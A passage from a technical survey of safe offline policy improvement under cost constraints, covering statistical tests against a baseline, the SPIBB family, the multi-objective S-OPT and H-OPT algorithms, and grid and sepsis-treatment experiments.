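This result is exact for one-step decisions, and for longer episodes if a single random draw decides which policy runs for the whole episode. Drawing again at every step gives a different result because the weights multiply. With the example's ratios over 100 independent steps, a half-and-half mixture at each step cuts the standard deviation of the weight from about 21 to about 2, while only halving the improvement in a cost that adds up over the steps. This may partly explain why mixing saved so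 much data in the 2015 Mountain Car experiments.

A policy that causes 0.05 more harm than the baseline meets a slack of ζ = 0.005 if it runs only a tenth of the time and the baseline runs the rest. Any policy can pass if it runs rarely enough, so ζ has to be an amount of extra harm that the operator would accept.

Copying the baseline selectively is more useful than mixing everywhere. Suppose that half of all situations are like the example and that in the other half both actions cause harm 10% of the time. A policy that plays B less often in every situation needs about 880 records to pass. A policy that plays B less often only in the first half and copies the baseline in the second needs about 540, because the situations where the choice makes no difference no longer add noise.

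Sawarni, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Learning with Abstention*, automate this for choices between two treatments. Their algorithm finds a set of policies that look nearly optimal on the training data. It then learns a policy that may abstain where these policies disagree, and uses the baseline wherever the learned policy abstains. The algorithm returns the combined policy only if it passes a paired test on held-out records. It tries several degrees of caution, starting with the least, and divides δ among the tests.

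In over 2,000 runs on synthetic data, the method returned a policy worse than the baseline at most 5% of the time. With 500 records or fewer, testing the policy with the highest estimated reward worked better than the abstaining version. With 1,000 or more, the abstaining version found improvements more often, and they were larger. These experiments measured reward, but the same test applies to cost with the sign reversed.

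### Where a zero-slack test fails

A zero-slack test can certify that a new policy's cost is no higher than the baseline's only by showing that it is lower. If the two policies differ but have exactly the same cost, the paired estimate of the difference is centred on zero, and its upper bound falls to zero or below only with probability δ, however long the logs are. This matters because new policies are usually meant to raise reward, and many that do so will leave cost about the same.

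A little slack solves this problem. Suppose both actions in the example caused harm 10% of the time, so the two policies had the same cost. With a slack of 0.005, or one extra harm per 200 decisions, the new policy would have an even chance of passing with about 680 records.

For a yes-or-no cost, only records with harm contribute to the paired estimate. The 268 records in the example contain about 27 harms, and the test depends on how these divide between A and B. If both actions caused harm a tenth as often, the test would need about 2,700 records to include the same number of harms.

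Logs without any harm say nothing about which policy is safer, and the normal bound, which is again zero, would pass a policy that is in fact worse. Such logs do limit how large the difference can be. By the rule of three, n harmless records put the baseline's harm rate below about 3/n with 95% confidence. If the largest weight is w_max and no action is missing, the new policy can exceed the baseline's rate by at most

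(w_max − 1) × 3/n

If the largest weight is 1.125 and none of 3,000 records contains a harm, the data rule out an increase of more than about one harm per 8,000 decisions. That bound can support a certificate only if the certificate allows some slack above the baseline's cost.

### Proportional limits and many candidates

A company may find it more natural to say "at most 10% more than now" than to name an absolute slack. *SNPL* defines safety in this way. For a cost that may rise by a proportion m, the difference for each record becomes

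(w − 1 − m)C

The two-action example shows how the form of the limit affects the amount of data:

| Requirement on the new policy's cost | Cost this allows | Test records for an even chance |
|---|---|---|
| At most 0.10 | 0.10 | about 2,220 |
| No higher than the baseline's | 0.10 | about 268 |
| At most 0.11 | 0.11 | about 554 |
| At most 10% above the baseline's | 0.11 | about 85 |
| At most 0.01 above the baseline's | 0.11 | about 67 |

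The proportional limit requires slightly more data than the absolute slack because the allowance depends on the baseline's unknown cost. The two smallest figures correspond to fewer than ten harms, so the normal bound is only a rough approximation for them.

SNPL tests many policies against several such limits at once. A Bonferroni correction, like the one in the insulin study, would divide the error allowance among all the tests. SNPL's noisy shortlist avoids this. Changing any one record changes the probability of any given shortlist by at most a factor of e^ε, so a modest correction is enough to make the bounds on the shortlisted policies valid:

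corrected allowance = (α − δ′) × exp(−nε²/2 − ε√(n ln(2/δ′)/2))

Here α is the overall chance of error, and δ′ is a small number that the algorithm picks to make the corrected allowance as large as possible. In the experiments, α was 0.1 and ε was 0.1/√n, which gives a corrected allowance of about 0.081 at any sample size. SNPL then divides this allowance only among the shortlisted policies and the limits on each. Besides the asymptotic version, SNPL has a version whose guarantee holds for any number of records.

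The main experiment used a randomised trial at a large technology company that gave half of the users one text-message treatment and the other half another. The candidates were 2,949 policies for choosing who gets which treatment, and about 13,000 records were available for testing. A policy had to keep more users than a baseline that treated everyone alike, without raising the cost of messages by more than 50%. The researchers drew samples of different sizes from the test records and ran each method 300 times.

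With 12,000 records and the guarantee that holds at any sample size, SNPL returned a new policy in 99.3% of runs. The best of the alternatives, which were a Bonferroni correction and three ways of splitting the data, did so in 34%. SNPL never returned a policy that broke a limit, but this is less reassuring because the "true" effects used to check it were themselves estimates.

An asymptotic guarantee can fail on small samples. When the splitting methods used 75% of the data for learning and had 500 records or fewer in total, up to 44% of the policies they returned broke a limit, when only 10% were permitted to.

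SNPL's advantage was largest when effects were tiny compared with the noise, and other methods beat it in some settings. On synthetic data with clearer effects and 2,500 candidates, SNPL found a safe improvement in 20% of runs, against 54% for the Bonferroni correction and 51% for a split that used a quarter of the data for learning. With 500 candidates, the Bonferroni correction found one in 63% of runs and SNPL in 19%. Even on the text-message data, the Bonferroni correction gave larger gains once there were 4,000 records and the guarantee was asymptotic.

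A recent use of the relative test is in best-of-N sampling, where a language model writes N responses to a prompt and a scoring program picks the highest-scoring one. The baseline is the same model with N = 1. Importance weights normally require the probability of each response, which companies that sell access to their models often do not disclose.

Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment*, show that the score's rank is enough. If a share r of the model's responses to a prompt would score lower than the logged one, and ties are negligible, the weight is

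w = N × r^(N − 1)

Extra samples from the model provide an estimate of r. For N = 4, the top response has a weight of 4 and the median response 0.5. The average squared weight is N²/(2N − 1), or about 2.3 for N = 4 and 32 for N = 64, so large values of N are much harder to certify.

Schweisthal and colleagues compute lower bounds on the improvement for all candidate values of N together, choose the value with the highest bound, and keep N = 1 if no bound is above zero. Their guarantee is asymptotic. Such a check is useful because, on a set of school mathematics problems, the scores of the chosen responses kept rising with N while the share of correct answers peaked and then fell.

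### Differences over many steps

In a one-step problem, the analyst can ignore whatever the two policies have in common. This is not quite true over several steps, because an early event can determine how much a later difference matters.

Narang, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2024) prove both parts of this in *Sample Complexity Reduction via Policy Difference Estimation in Tabular Reinforcement Learning*. They study algorithms that collect their own data to find the best of several policies, so their sample sizes do not carry over directly to fixed logs. For contextual bandits, which are one-step problems where the action has no effect on the next situation, they prove that estimating the differences between policies is enough. The amount of data needed depends on the noise in those differences relative to the size of the gaps, even if nobody knows beforehand how common each situation is.

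Their counterexample for sequential problems has two steps. The first step usually leads to a common state, in which both policies act alike, and occasionally to one of two rare states. Each policy acts well in a different rare state. Which policy is better therefore depends on which rare state comes up more often, and that is determined by the first step, where the policies do not differ.

If the rare states come up with a probability of order ε, a measure based only on differences puts the difficulty at no more than 15, however small ε is. But Narang and colleagues prove that any algorithm needs at least

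(1/ε) × ln(1/(2.4δ))

episodes on average. For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05 this is about 212. Estimating each policy separately is much worse, since the data required grows with 1/ε² rather than 1/ε.

Their solution is to learn how one reference policy behaves and then estimate only how each other policy departs from it. This adds a term for learning the reference policy, which in the counterexample grows with 1/ε. They note that this term disappears if the reference policy has already run for a very long time, as a baseline with long logs has. The estimate still requires enough records of the new policy's actions where it departs from the baseline, and of the states that those departures lead to. Long logs contain neither kind of record if the baseline never varies its actions.

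### Judging both policies in the same model

An analyst can also use the logs to build a model of how each action changes the situation, then calculate each policy's performance in that model. Limited data leave many models plausible, and the comparison depends on how the analyst handles this uncertainty.

The standard method takes the new policy's performance in its worst plausible model and compares it with the baseline's performance in its best one. Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, object that these are usually two different models, and only one of them can be true. They work with reward, where higher is better, and give an example in which the new policy makes a better choice in a well-understood state. Both policies then act identically in a poorly understood one:

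| | Favourable model | Unfavourable model |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline's reward | 10 | −10 |
| New policy's reward | 11 | −9 |
| Difference | 1 | 1 |

The standard method compares −9 with 10 and rejects the new policy, although it is better by 1 in both models. If the uncertainty is large enough, even the baseline fails this test against itself. Petrik and colleagues instead look for the policy with the best guaranteed improvement:

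maximise over policies π: the minimum over plausible models M of [reward of π in M − reward of baseline in M]

The baseline scores zero, so the best policy scores at least zero. If the true model is among the plausible ones, that policy is at least as good as the baseline. The same calculation applies to a cost limit, with the signs reversed.

The best policy may have to choose actions at random. Suppose that one action improves on the baseline by 1 in the first of two models and by 0 in the second, and that another action improves on it by 0 in the first and by 1 in the second. Neither action guarantees any improvement, but choosing between them with equal probability guarantees an expected improvement of one half.

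This precision makes the problem harder to compute. Petrik and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time as problems grow. Even finding the worst model for one given policy is NP-hard. The worst model for a single policy's reward is easy to find, because an algorithm can work out the worst outcome state by state. This doesn't work for the difference between two policies' rewards, because an outcome that hurts the new policy may also hurt the baseline. Whether it hurts the new policy more depends on how often each policy reaches that state, which depends on the outcomes assumed in the other states.

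The proof uses Boolean satisfiability, the standard hard problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false values makes a logical formula true. It represents those values as uncertain outcomes shared by both policies, so a fast way to find the worst model would also solve satisfiability.

The problem becomes tractable if the analyst knows exactly what happens under the baseline. The baseline's reward is then the same in every plausible model, so only the new policy's worst case matters. The practical algorithm of Petrik and colleagues assumes this by setting the error to zero for every action the baseline takes. They justify this on the grounds that the baseline usually produced the logs, so data on its actions are plentiful, and that errors in the estimates for those actions tend to affect both policies alike. But the assumption is never exactly true, so the simplified algorithm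 does not have the full guarantee.

The method did well in two simulations from 2016, a grid representing customers using a website and a battery that bought and sold electricity. With little data, it improved on the baseline more than the standard method did, by changing only the actions whose estimated effects were fairly certain. A policy computed as if the estimated model were correct could be much worse than the baseline.

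A certificate also needs error bounds that hold with high probability for every state and action together. Petrik and colleagues use

error = √( (2/N) × ln(S × A × 2^S / δ) )

where N is the number of times the logs contain a given action in a given state, S is the number of states and A is the number of actions. The error is the total difference between the estimated and true probabilities of the next state, which can be at most 2. With 10 states, 5 actions and δ = 0.05, 1,000 records of one pair leave an error of 0.17, and reducing it to 0.05 takes about 11,000 records of that pair. Galesloot and colleagues formulate the problem in the same way with a slack ζ, and they too consider the amount of data substantial. They turn instead to methods that keep the baseline's behaviour wherever a state and action appear too rarely in the logs.

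## Multi-objective baseline bootstrapping and its tests

The certificates described so far come from using a statistical bound to accept or reject a policy that an algorithm proposes. A guarantee can also come from restricting which policies the algorithm may propose. If the new policy departs from the baseline only where the logs contain plenty of records, a lack of data elsewhere matters little, because the two policies act alike in those places. In 2021, Satija and colleagues built on two single-reward methods from 2019 to apply this idea to several rewards and costs at once.

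### Copying the baseline where records are few

*Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2019) introduced the first of these methods, SPIBB. "Bootstrapping" here means falling back on the baseline, not resampling the data. SPIBB assumes a limited number of states and actions, so that an algorithm can count how often each state-action pair occurs in the logs.

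The algorithm first estimates a model of the environment from the logs. If the logs contain an action 50 times in some state, and a particular next state followed 10 of those times, the model gives that outcome a probability of 0.2. The algorithm then looks for the policy with the highest reward in this model, but wherever the logs contain fewer than N records of an action in a state, the new policy must take that action with the same probability as the baseline.

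Suppose the baseline chooses among three actions with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and only the third has too few records. The new policy keeps the third action's probability at 0.2 and gives the remaining 0.8 to whichever of the other two actions scores higher in the model.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy's reward is no lower than the baseline's minus

ζ = 4 × v_max / (1 − γ) × √( (2/N) × ln(2 × S × A × 2^S / δ) ) − estimated gain

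S and A are again the numbers of states and actions. With discount factor γ, a reward t steps ahead counts γ^t times as much as one now, and v_max is the largest possible size of the discounted total. The estimated gain is the new policy's advantage over the baseline in the estimated model.

The square root is almost the same error bound that Petrik and colleagues use. Their method needs enough records of every state-action pair. In every experiment by Laroche and colleagues, the rarest pair had so few records that this bound would have been 2, the largest possible error. SPIBB needs N records only for the pairs whose probabilities it changes.

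But making ζ small requires a very large N. In *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations*, Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues (2022) calculated N for Wet Chicken, a standard problem in which a boat earns more the closer it drifts to a waterfall but must start again if it goes over. The river has only 25 positions and the boat has 5 actions. With δ = 0.05, a discount of 0.95 and a slack of 8, the formula requires about 2.1 million records per pair (they report 1.8 million). That slack is generous, since it would let a policy fall from the baseline's score of 29.5 to 21.5, close to the 20.7 scored by acting at random.

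In practice, researchers treat N as a setting to tune. In Scholl and colleagues' experiments, the best values were 7 and 10, for which the formula gives no guarantee. Laroche and colleagues also tried a looser rule that lets the new policy take a poorly recorded action less often than the baseline does, but not more often. This version has no guarantee, yet in their experiments it was even safer than the original and usually earned more reward.

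### Rationing the deviation

SPIBB either frees a pair completely or freezes it. Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, replaced this switch with a budget. Their method, Soft-SPIBB, gives every pair an error e(x, a) that shrinks as the number of its records grows. In each state x, the new policy π may differ from the baseline b only as far as

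Σ e(x, a) × |π(a|x) − b(a|x)| ≤ ε

where the sum runs over the actions and ε is the deviation budget. Take ε = 0.02 and suppose that two actions have an error of 0.05 each, while a third has a hundred times fewer records and so an error of 0.5. The policy can move 0.02 / (0.05 + 0.05) = 0.2 of its probability between the first two actions, but only 0.02 / (0.05 + 0.5), or about 0.036, to the third.

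Nadjahi and colleagues compared Soft-SPIBB with SPIBB on randomly generated problems with 50 states. They measured the average reward of the worst runs as well as of all runs, because a method can do well on average and still sometimes return a terrible policy. Soft-SPIBB beat SPIBB on both measures. Its worst 0.1% of runs averaged at least the baseline's reward, except when the baseline was close to optimal and the logs held fewer than 20 episodes.

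### One constraint for every objective

Both methods handle a single reward. Satija and colleagues require the new policy to do at least as well as the baseline, up to a slack, on every objective separately, with costs again counted as negative rewards. Their main algorithm is S-OPT.

1. Build the estimated model from the logs, including the average of every reward and cost for each pair.
2. Compute the error e(x, a) of each pair from its number of records.
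3. For each objective, calculate the baseline's advantages in the model. An action's advantage is the change in the expected total from taking that action once and following the baseline afterwards.
4. In each state, choose the action probabilities that maximise a weighted sum of the objectives, while keeping the deviation within ε and the average advantage at zero or above for every objective.
5. Evaluate the resulting policy in the model and repeat step 4 until the policy stops changing.

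The user supplies the weights in step 4. They determine what the policy is optimized for but do not affect the constraints, so a badly chosen weight cannot result in a policy that trades more harm for more reward. A single constraint on the weighted sum would allow that trade, because a large gain on one objective could offset a loss on another.

Constraining each state separately is enough because of a standard identity. On any objective, the difference between the two policies' totals is proportional to

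Σ (how often the new policy visits x) × (its average advantage in x)

summed over the states. If no state has a negative average advantage, the total cannot be negative either, however the new policy changes the frequency of visits. The drawback is caution. An advantage assumes that the baseline takes over after one step, so the constraint can rule out an action that pays off only if the new policy also acts differently later.

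Step 4 is a linear program, an optimisation problem that standard software solves quickly. The absolute values in the deviation budget are not linear, but Nadjahi and colleagues had already handled them in the usual way, by adding one variable per action and requiring it to be at least as large as both π − b and b − π.

The program always has a solution, because the baseline itself satisfies every constraint. Its deviation is zero, and so is its average advantage over itself. (Satija and colleagues remark that the method can also handle fixed limits, in which case it may have to return "no solution found".)

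Adding objectives increases the statistical error very little. The error that S-OPT assigns to a pair is the square root in SPIBB's formula, with the pair's own number of records in place of N. The large term in it, 2^S, accounts for the error in estimating where each action leads, and all objectives use the same estimates. Each further objective adds only one more average per pair. The error in those averages grows with the square root of a logarithm, so going from 2 objectives to 20 in a problem with 400 pairs and δ = 0.1 raises that error by about 11%.

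The main drawback of extra objectives is that they leave less room for improvement. Suppose action B in the two-action example earned more reward than A but also caused more harm. Playing B less often than the baseline does would lower reward, and playing it more often would raise cost, so only the baseline would pass, however much data the logs contained. In a test with several kinds of hazard, S-OPT still found improvements with up to 17 objectives. With more than 17, returning the baseline became the best choice.

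### The size of the guaranteed slack

Satija and colleagues state that, with probability at least 1 − δ, S-OPT's policy is worse than the baseline on any objective by at most

ε × v_max / (1 − γ)

The experiments use a discount of 0.99. If each step costs at most 1, the discounted total lies between 0 and 100, so v_max is 100 and the slack is 10,000 × ε. The table compares this slack with the freedom each budget gives the policy in a world of 100 states and 4 actions, with δ = 0.1.

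| Deviation budget ε | Guaranteed slack in cost | Probability that can move between two actions with 1,000 records each |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 1 | about 0.013% |
| 0.01 | 100 | about 1.3% |
| 0.1 | 1,000 | about 13% |
| 1 | 10,000 | no limit |

A slack of 100 covers the whole range of the cost, so the guarantee is already vacuous at ε = 0.01. It starts to be informative at ε = 0.0001, but the policy can then hardly differ from the baseline. Any low failure rate at the larger budgets is therefore an experimental result on those particular problems, not a consequence of the theorem.

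Long horizons explain only part of this looseness. In the one-step example, with 1,000 records and δ = 0.05, the errors are about 0.11 for action A and 0.23 for B. Moving 0.1 of the probability from B to A requires a budget of about 0.034, and with no future steps the slack is also 0.034. So S-OPT's theorem allows the new policy's cost to reach 0.134, compared with the baseline's 0.10. The average paired test on the same records, using the normal bound, shows that the new policy's cost is at least 0.005 lower than the baseline's.

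The theorem is so much weaker because it assumes the worst-case error for each action and leaves out both how much the costs actually vary and the estimated gain. Its advantage is in long episodes. Laroche and colleagues note that methods based on importance weights can need exponentially more data as the horizon grows, whereas the slack in S-OPT's theorem grows only as 1/(1 − γ)², the square of the horizon.

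The proof also has a gap. Scholl and colleagues found fault with both of Soft-SPIBB's safety theorems. One assumes that a state-action pair's error roughly limits the average error of the pairs that follow it. Their counterexample is a state with a single action that leads to n final states with equal probability. The final states split the first state's visits, so their errors are at least √n times as large on average. At a discount of 0.95, two final states are enough to break the assumption. On randomly generated problems, Scholl and colleagues never found it to hold for all pairs at a discount above 0.6.

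The other theorem, on which S-OPT relies, requires the policy's average advantage to be nonnegative in every state. S-OPT enforces this condition in every round of improvement, but Soft-SPIBB is guaranteed to meet it only if it stops after one round. The proof is flawed because it applies Hoeffding's inequality to values calculated from the estimated model, which are not averages of independent observations.

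Scholl and colleagues repaired the theorem by averaging the returns that followed each pair in the logs, provided those returns are independent. Satija and colleagues take their advantages from the estimated model, so the corrected theorem does not cover S-OPT as they wrote it. Computing each objective's advantages from observed returns should make the theorem apply, but would not reduce the slack.

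### The importance-sampling variant

Satija and colleagues also propose a second algorithm, H-OPT, which extends the 2015 test to several objectives. With d objectives, a policy passes if its importance-weighted estimate on the held-out records satisfies, for every objective,

estimate − margin ≥ baseline's average in the logs

Each margin has an error probability of δ/d, so adding objectives increases the data needed more here than in S-OPT. Under the normal approximation with δ = 0.1, going from 1 objective to 17 roughly quadruples the data needed.

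The test treats the baseline's average as exact, as in the 2015 Mountain Car experiments, so the margin does not account for sampling error in that average.

How much this matters depends on which records the baseline's average comes from. Suppose that both actions in the two-action example cause harm 10% of the time and that δ = 0.05. A policy whose cost is just above the baseline's should then pass at most 5% of the time. If the baseline's average comes from a separate set of records of the same size, the policy passes about 12% of the time. If it comes from the same records, most of the error cancels and the policy almost never passes, but the test is stricter than it needs to be. In the original example, it requires as many records as a test against a fixed limit of 0.10, about eight times as many as a paired test.

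A smaller problem is that H-OPT tries up to ten mixtures of the new policy and the baseline on the same test records and returns the best one that passes. Satija and colleagues do not divide δ among the ten. Because the mixtures are very similar, the true failure probability likely rises by much less than a factor of ten, but the proof does not cover this step.

### The grid experiment

The main experiment used 100 random 10-by-10 grids. A robot starts in one corner and must reach the opposite corner. Each move succeeds only with some probability, and about 30% of the cells are pits. The robot earns 1,000 for reaching the goal and loses 1 for every other step. A separate cost counts the steps it spends in pits.

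Satija and colleagues first computed the best policy that spends at most two steps in pits. They then made baselines by mixing this policy with random moves, with the policy making up 10%, 40%, 70% or 90% of the mix. They collected 10, 50, 500 or 2,000 episodes from each baseline. With three choices of weights, this gave 1,200 runs for each dataset size. They set δ to 0.1. Because they knew the real worlds, they could calculate the true performance of every returned policy.

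A method that only maximised the weighted sum failed often, however much data it had. Adding the advantage constraints without a deviation budget reduced failures when data were plentiful, but failures remained common with few episodes, when the estimated advantages were unreliable. S-OPT and H-OPT both failed less than 10% of the time at every dataset size. S-OPT failed more often with ε = 1 than with ε = 0.1, as expected with a looser budget.

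With tuned settings, S-OPT improved on the baseline more than H-OPT did from the same data. But Satija and colleagues tuned the settings on a grid where they could compute true performance, and they discarded any setting that broke a constraint there. An analyst who has only logs cannot do this, and the choice of ε matters even more because the theorem gives no useful guidance on it.

Satija and colleagues also compared S-OPT with a method that Le, Voloshin and Yue published in 2019, which learns under cost limits by repeatedly adjusting a penalty on cost. Its guarantee depends on a bound on how much more often any policy would reach a given state and action than they appear in the logs. Nobody can verify this bound from the logs, and it is infinite if the baseline never visits some part of the environment. With few episodes, the method often failed under every setting that Satija and colleagues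 tried, even when its optimisation had converged.

As in the insulin study, a penalty did not protect against doing worse than the baseline when data were scarce. The result is weaker evidence about current penalty methods. The 2025 method of Chemingui and colleagues, for instance, no longer evaluates each policy from the logs or trains it to convergence in every round.

In all these comparisons, a run counted as a failure if the new policy took longer to reach the goal than the baseline or spent more steps in pits. The limit of two steps was used to construct the baselines but not to score the runs. A policy that spent five steps in pits could succeed if the baseline spent six, and one that spent 1.5 failed if the baseline spent 1.4. The experiment therefore tests how well the methods meet a baseline-relative limit but cannot show whether a relative or a fixed limit works better on the same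 data.

### The sepsis study

The second experiment used hospital records of patients with sepsis, a life-threatening organ failure caused by the body's response to an infection. Doctors treat sepsis with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, but the right doses for a given patient are hard to determine.

Satija and colleagues used the records of 20,954 patients from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive care records. They grouped the patients' conditions into 750 states and the doses into 25 actions, with one decision every four hours. A policy scored 100 if the patient survived and −100 if not, discounted by the length of the stay. A separate cost of 10 applied to every rare treatment, meaning an action that doctors had chosen fewer than ten times in that state. The baseline was the clinicians' behaviour. Its probabilities were not recorded, and *Safe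 Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2019) derives bounds for this situation.

Nobody could try the new policies on patients, so the scores below are estimates from held-out records. They come from a "doubly robust" estimator, which uses importance weights to correct a model's predictions.

| Objective | Policy | Survival score | Rare-treatment cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| | Clinicians | 64.8 | 13.6 |
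| Survival only | Weighted sum, no constraints | 97.7 | 27.6 |
| | With advantage constraints | 91.6 | 15.2 |
| | S-OPT | 66.1 | 13.4 |
| | H-OPT | 66.0 | 13.4 |
| Survival and common treatments | Weighted sum, no constraints | 87.2 | 2.4 |
| | With advantage constraints | 86.8 | 2.5 |
| | S-OPT | 86.8 | 2.5 |
| | H-OPT | 86.4 | 2.6 |

When the objective was survival alone, the unconstrained policy doubled the cost of rare treatments, while S-OPT and H-OPT did no worse than the clinicians on either survival or that cost. But H-OPT probably just returned the clinicians' policy. Its survival score of 65.95 exactly matches the one Satija and colleagues give elsewhere for the clinicians on a test set.

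S-OPT's improvement was small because its budget was only 0.01. A budget of 0.1 raised the survival score to 73.7, but the two estimators then gave different costs for rare treatments. One estimate was 12.3, below the clinicians' 13.6, and the other was 13.8, above it.

When the objective also rewarded common treatments, every method did well, including the one without constraints. S-OPT's scores matched those it obtained with no deviation budget, so the good result did not come from baseline bootstrapping. Satija and colleagues say such a fortunate choice of weights is rare, and the grid experiment supports this claim.

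The survival scores are hard to believe. About 14% of the patients died, which corresponds to the clinicians' score of 64.8. If every patient had survived and stayed as long as before, the score would have been about 89. The unconstrained policy's score of 97.7 exceeds this, and even S-OPT's 86.8 would mean that only 1% or 2% of patients died. Satija and colleagues warn that the estimates are a proxy and that the policies are not ready for use.

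The policies can also be compared with medical practice without relying on these estimates. In 722 of the 750 states, clinicians most often gave no vasopressors. The policy that maximised survival alone recommended them in 562 of those states, including 295 at a high dose. An S-OPT policy that pursued both objectives recommended them in only 93, including 47 at a high dose, even though it was one of the two S-OPT policies that departed furthest from the baseline. The difference between the two policies comes from the added cost on rare treatments and the advantage constraints, since the deviation budget was not binding.

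Giving rare treatments a cost also worked better than deleting them from the data. When Satija and colleagues removed every action with fewer than 100 records in its state, the policy trained on survival alone scored 11.3. Keeping those actions and giving them a cost produced a score of 86.8.

None of this amounts to a certificate, because Satija and colleagues set δ to 1 for S-OPT and tuned only ε, as Nadjahi and colleagues had advised. The formal guarantee therefore held with a probability of at least zero. Even with a small δ, a budget of 0.01 would have given a slack of 100 on the survival score and 1,000 on the cost of rare treatments.

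### Tighter bounds

Later work has reduced the data that such guarantees need, though not by enough. In *More for Less*, Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues (2023) addressed the term 2^S, which arises because an action might lead to any of the S states. They replace the question of which state the action led to with a series of yes-or-no questions, asking whether it led to the first state, if not, whether it led to the second, and so on. Each question has only two outcomes, so its answer is much easier to estimate. The series adds imaginary states, but their number affects the data requirement only logarithmically.

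The change affects the proof alone, and the SPIBB algorithm runs exactly as before. In the formula for the required number of records, the factor ln(2 × S × A × 2^S / δ) becomes

ln(8 × S² × A² / δ)

For 100 states, 4 actions and δ = 0.1, this falls from 78 to 16. With a discount of 0.95, values between −1 and 1 and a slack of 0.1, the requirement falls from about 100 million records per pair to about 21 million. A second bound in the same paper lowers the requirement further, but Wienhöft and colleagues acknowledge that it is still above 10 million and infeasible in practice.

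They therefore tested the idea indirectly. They picked a practical threshold for SPIBB, worked out the slack it implied, and then used the lower threshold that their own bounds allow for the same slack. On a 25-state grid, the policy began to improve on the baseline with about half as much data.

Scholl and colleagues instead ran their corrected version of Soft-SPIBB on Wet Chicken with a budget chosen to guarantee a score of at least 21.5. The baseline scored 29.5, and the best possible score was 43.1. With a million recorded steps, the worst 1% of their policies averaged 32.1. Replacing Hoeffding's inequality with one that accounts for the variance of the returns raised this to 35.4.

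An older method called DUIPI did better still. It estimates how uncertain each action's value is and avoids actions with uncertain values. With the same million steps, its worst 1% averaged 38.0, and its lower bound was 37.6. That bound relies on a normal distribution and ignores correlations between the estimates, so it is only approximate. Each method's bound held in all 10,000 runs, although it only had to hold in 99% of them, which suggests that the bounds are still looser than necessary.

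Scholl and colleagues also compared the methods with settings tuned for performance. Methods that restrict the policy had the best worst-case results when data were scarce, while methods that penalise uncertain values had the best average results. Within the SPIBB family, the version of Soft-SPIBB that performed best lets the policy reduce the probability of an uncertain action without counting the reduction towards the limit on policy changes. Like the looser rule of Laroche and colleagues, this version has no proof of safety.

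*Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (2025) also aims to reduce the amount of data needed, by exploiting structure in the environment. Such structure is the most promising source of large reductions because the bounds above treat each state-action pair separately.

### Problems with too many states to count

All of these guarantees require counting, which is impossible when states are images or continuous measurements. Nadjahi and colleagues replaced the counts with a rough measure of how many similar records the logs contain. This version has no guarantee, but they used it to train a neural network to control a simulated helicopter. With 10,000 recorded steps and the best setting, the worst 10% of the resulting policies scored higher on average than the baseline. An ordinary network trained without the restriction did very badly.

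Wei, Ghosh and colleagues (2024) prove a guarantee for such problems in *Adversarially Trained Weighted Actor-Critic for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*. Their algorithm, WSAC, trains an actor, which proposes a policy, against two critics, which estimate the policy's reward and cost. Each critic is trained to give an estimate that is consistent with the logs but makes the policy look bad compared with a reference policy, which can be the baseline. The actor then improves the policy using these pessimistic estimates.

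As in the method of Petrik and colleagues, a policy that beats the reference even under the most pessimistic plausible estimates should also beat it in practice. Wei and colleagues prove that WSAC can outperform any reference policy while keeping the same level of safety, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of records.

Their main advance over Le, Voloshin and Yue concerns coverage. The older guarantee requires the logs to cover every policy that the algorithm might consider. In safety problems, as Wei and colleagues point out, this would mean collecting data on every dangerous state and action. WSAC needs coverage only of the policy it has to match, which they measure by

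C = √( average over the logs of [d(x, a) / μ(x, a)]² )

Here d is how often that policy reaches a state and takes an action there, and μ is how often the pair occurs in the logs. C is the square root of an average squared weight, like the one that determines how much information weighted records carry. It compares overall frequencies instead of multiplying a ratio for every step, so it doesn't necessarily become very large in long episodes. If the baseline produced the logs and also serves as the reference, C is 1, its smallest possible value.

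In a small demonstration, Wei and colleagues generated logs from various mixtures of an optimal and a random policy. WSAC found safe improvements even where the policy that generated the logs exceeded the cost limit. It also beat the competing methods on several simulated control tasks. The theorem is not a certificate, because it assumes that the chosen function families can represent the true values well, which an analyst cannot confirm from the logs.

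Most neural methods lack such a theorem but still limit how far the policy may move. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* presents the usual formulation, which sets a single tolerance for this movement. Soft-SPIBB instead allows larger changes where there are more records. *Deep SPI* (2025) pursues safe policy improvement with world models, which are learned models of how the environment responds to actions.

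## Combining a fixed limit with a known baseline

An operator who already knows what the baseline costs can certify a fixed limit with much less data. Any policy's expected cost is the baseline's cost plus the difference between the two:

J(π) = J(baseline) + [J(π) − J(baseline)]

A paired estimate of the difference between the new policy's cost, J(π), and the baseline's cost is often far more precise than an estimate of J(π) alone. Satija and colleagues remark that a relative guarantee can be turned into a fixed one by adding a bound on the baseline's cost to the bound on the difference, which gives a bound on J(π). The algorithm returns the policy if that total is within the fixed limit, and "no solution found" otherwise.

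### What a known baseline cost saves

The table applies the identity to the two-action example, with 1,000 records, normal bounds and δ = 0.05.

| Method | Baseline's cost | Bound on the difference | Bound on the new policy's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct bound | not used | not used | 0.105 |
| Both parts from the same logs, δ/2 each | at most 0.119 | −0.004 | 0.115 |
| Baseline's cost known from other data | 0.10 | −0.005 | 0.095 |

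Only the last method certifies a limit of 0.10. Bounding both parts from the same logs gives a looser bound than bounding the new policy's cost directly, and with normal bounds this kind of split never helps. The estimate is 0.09 either way, because C + (w − 1)C = wC, but adding two bounds allows for large errors in both parts at once, and each bound gets only half of δ.

It does help when the baseline's cost comes from a much larger record. That record needs only the costs, without the actions or their probabilities. A hospital might have one year of detailed dosing logs but ten years of injury counts. If N such records are independent of the n logged decisions, the margin on the new policy's cost is

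1.645 × √( 0.09/N + 0.0099/n )

With 1,000 logged decisions, the new policy has an even chance of passing a limit of 0.10 once N reaches about 3,300. Without the extra records, the analyst would need about 2,220 logged decisions for the same chance.

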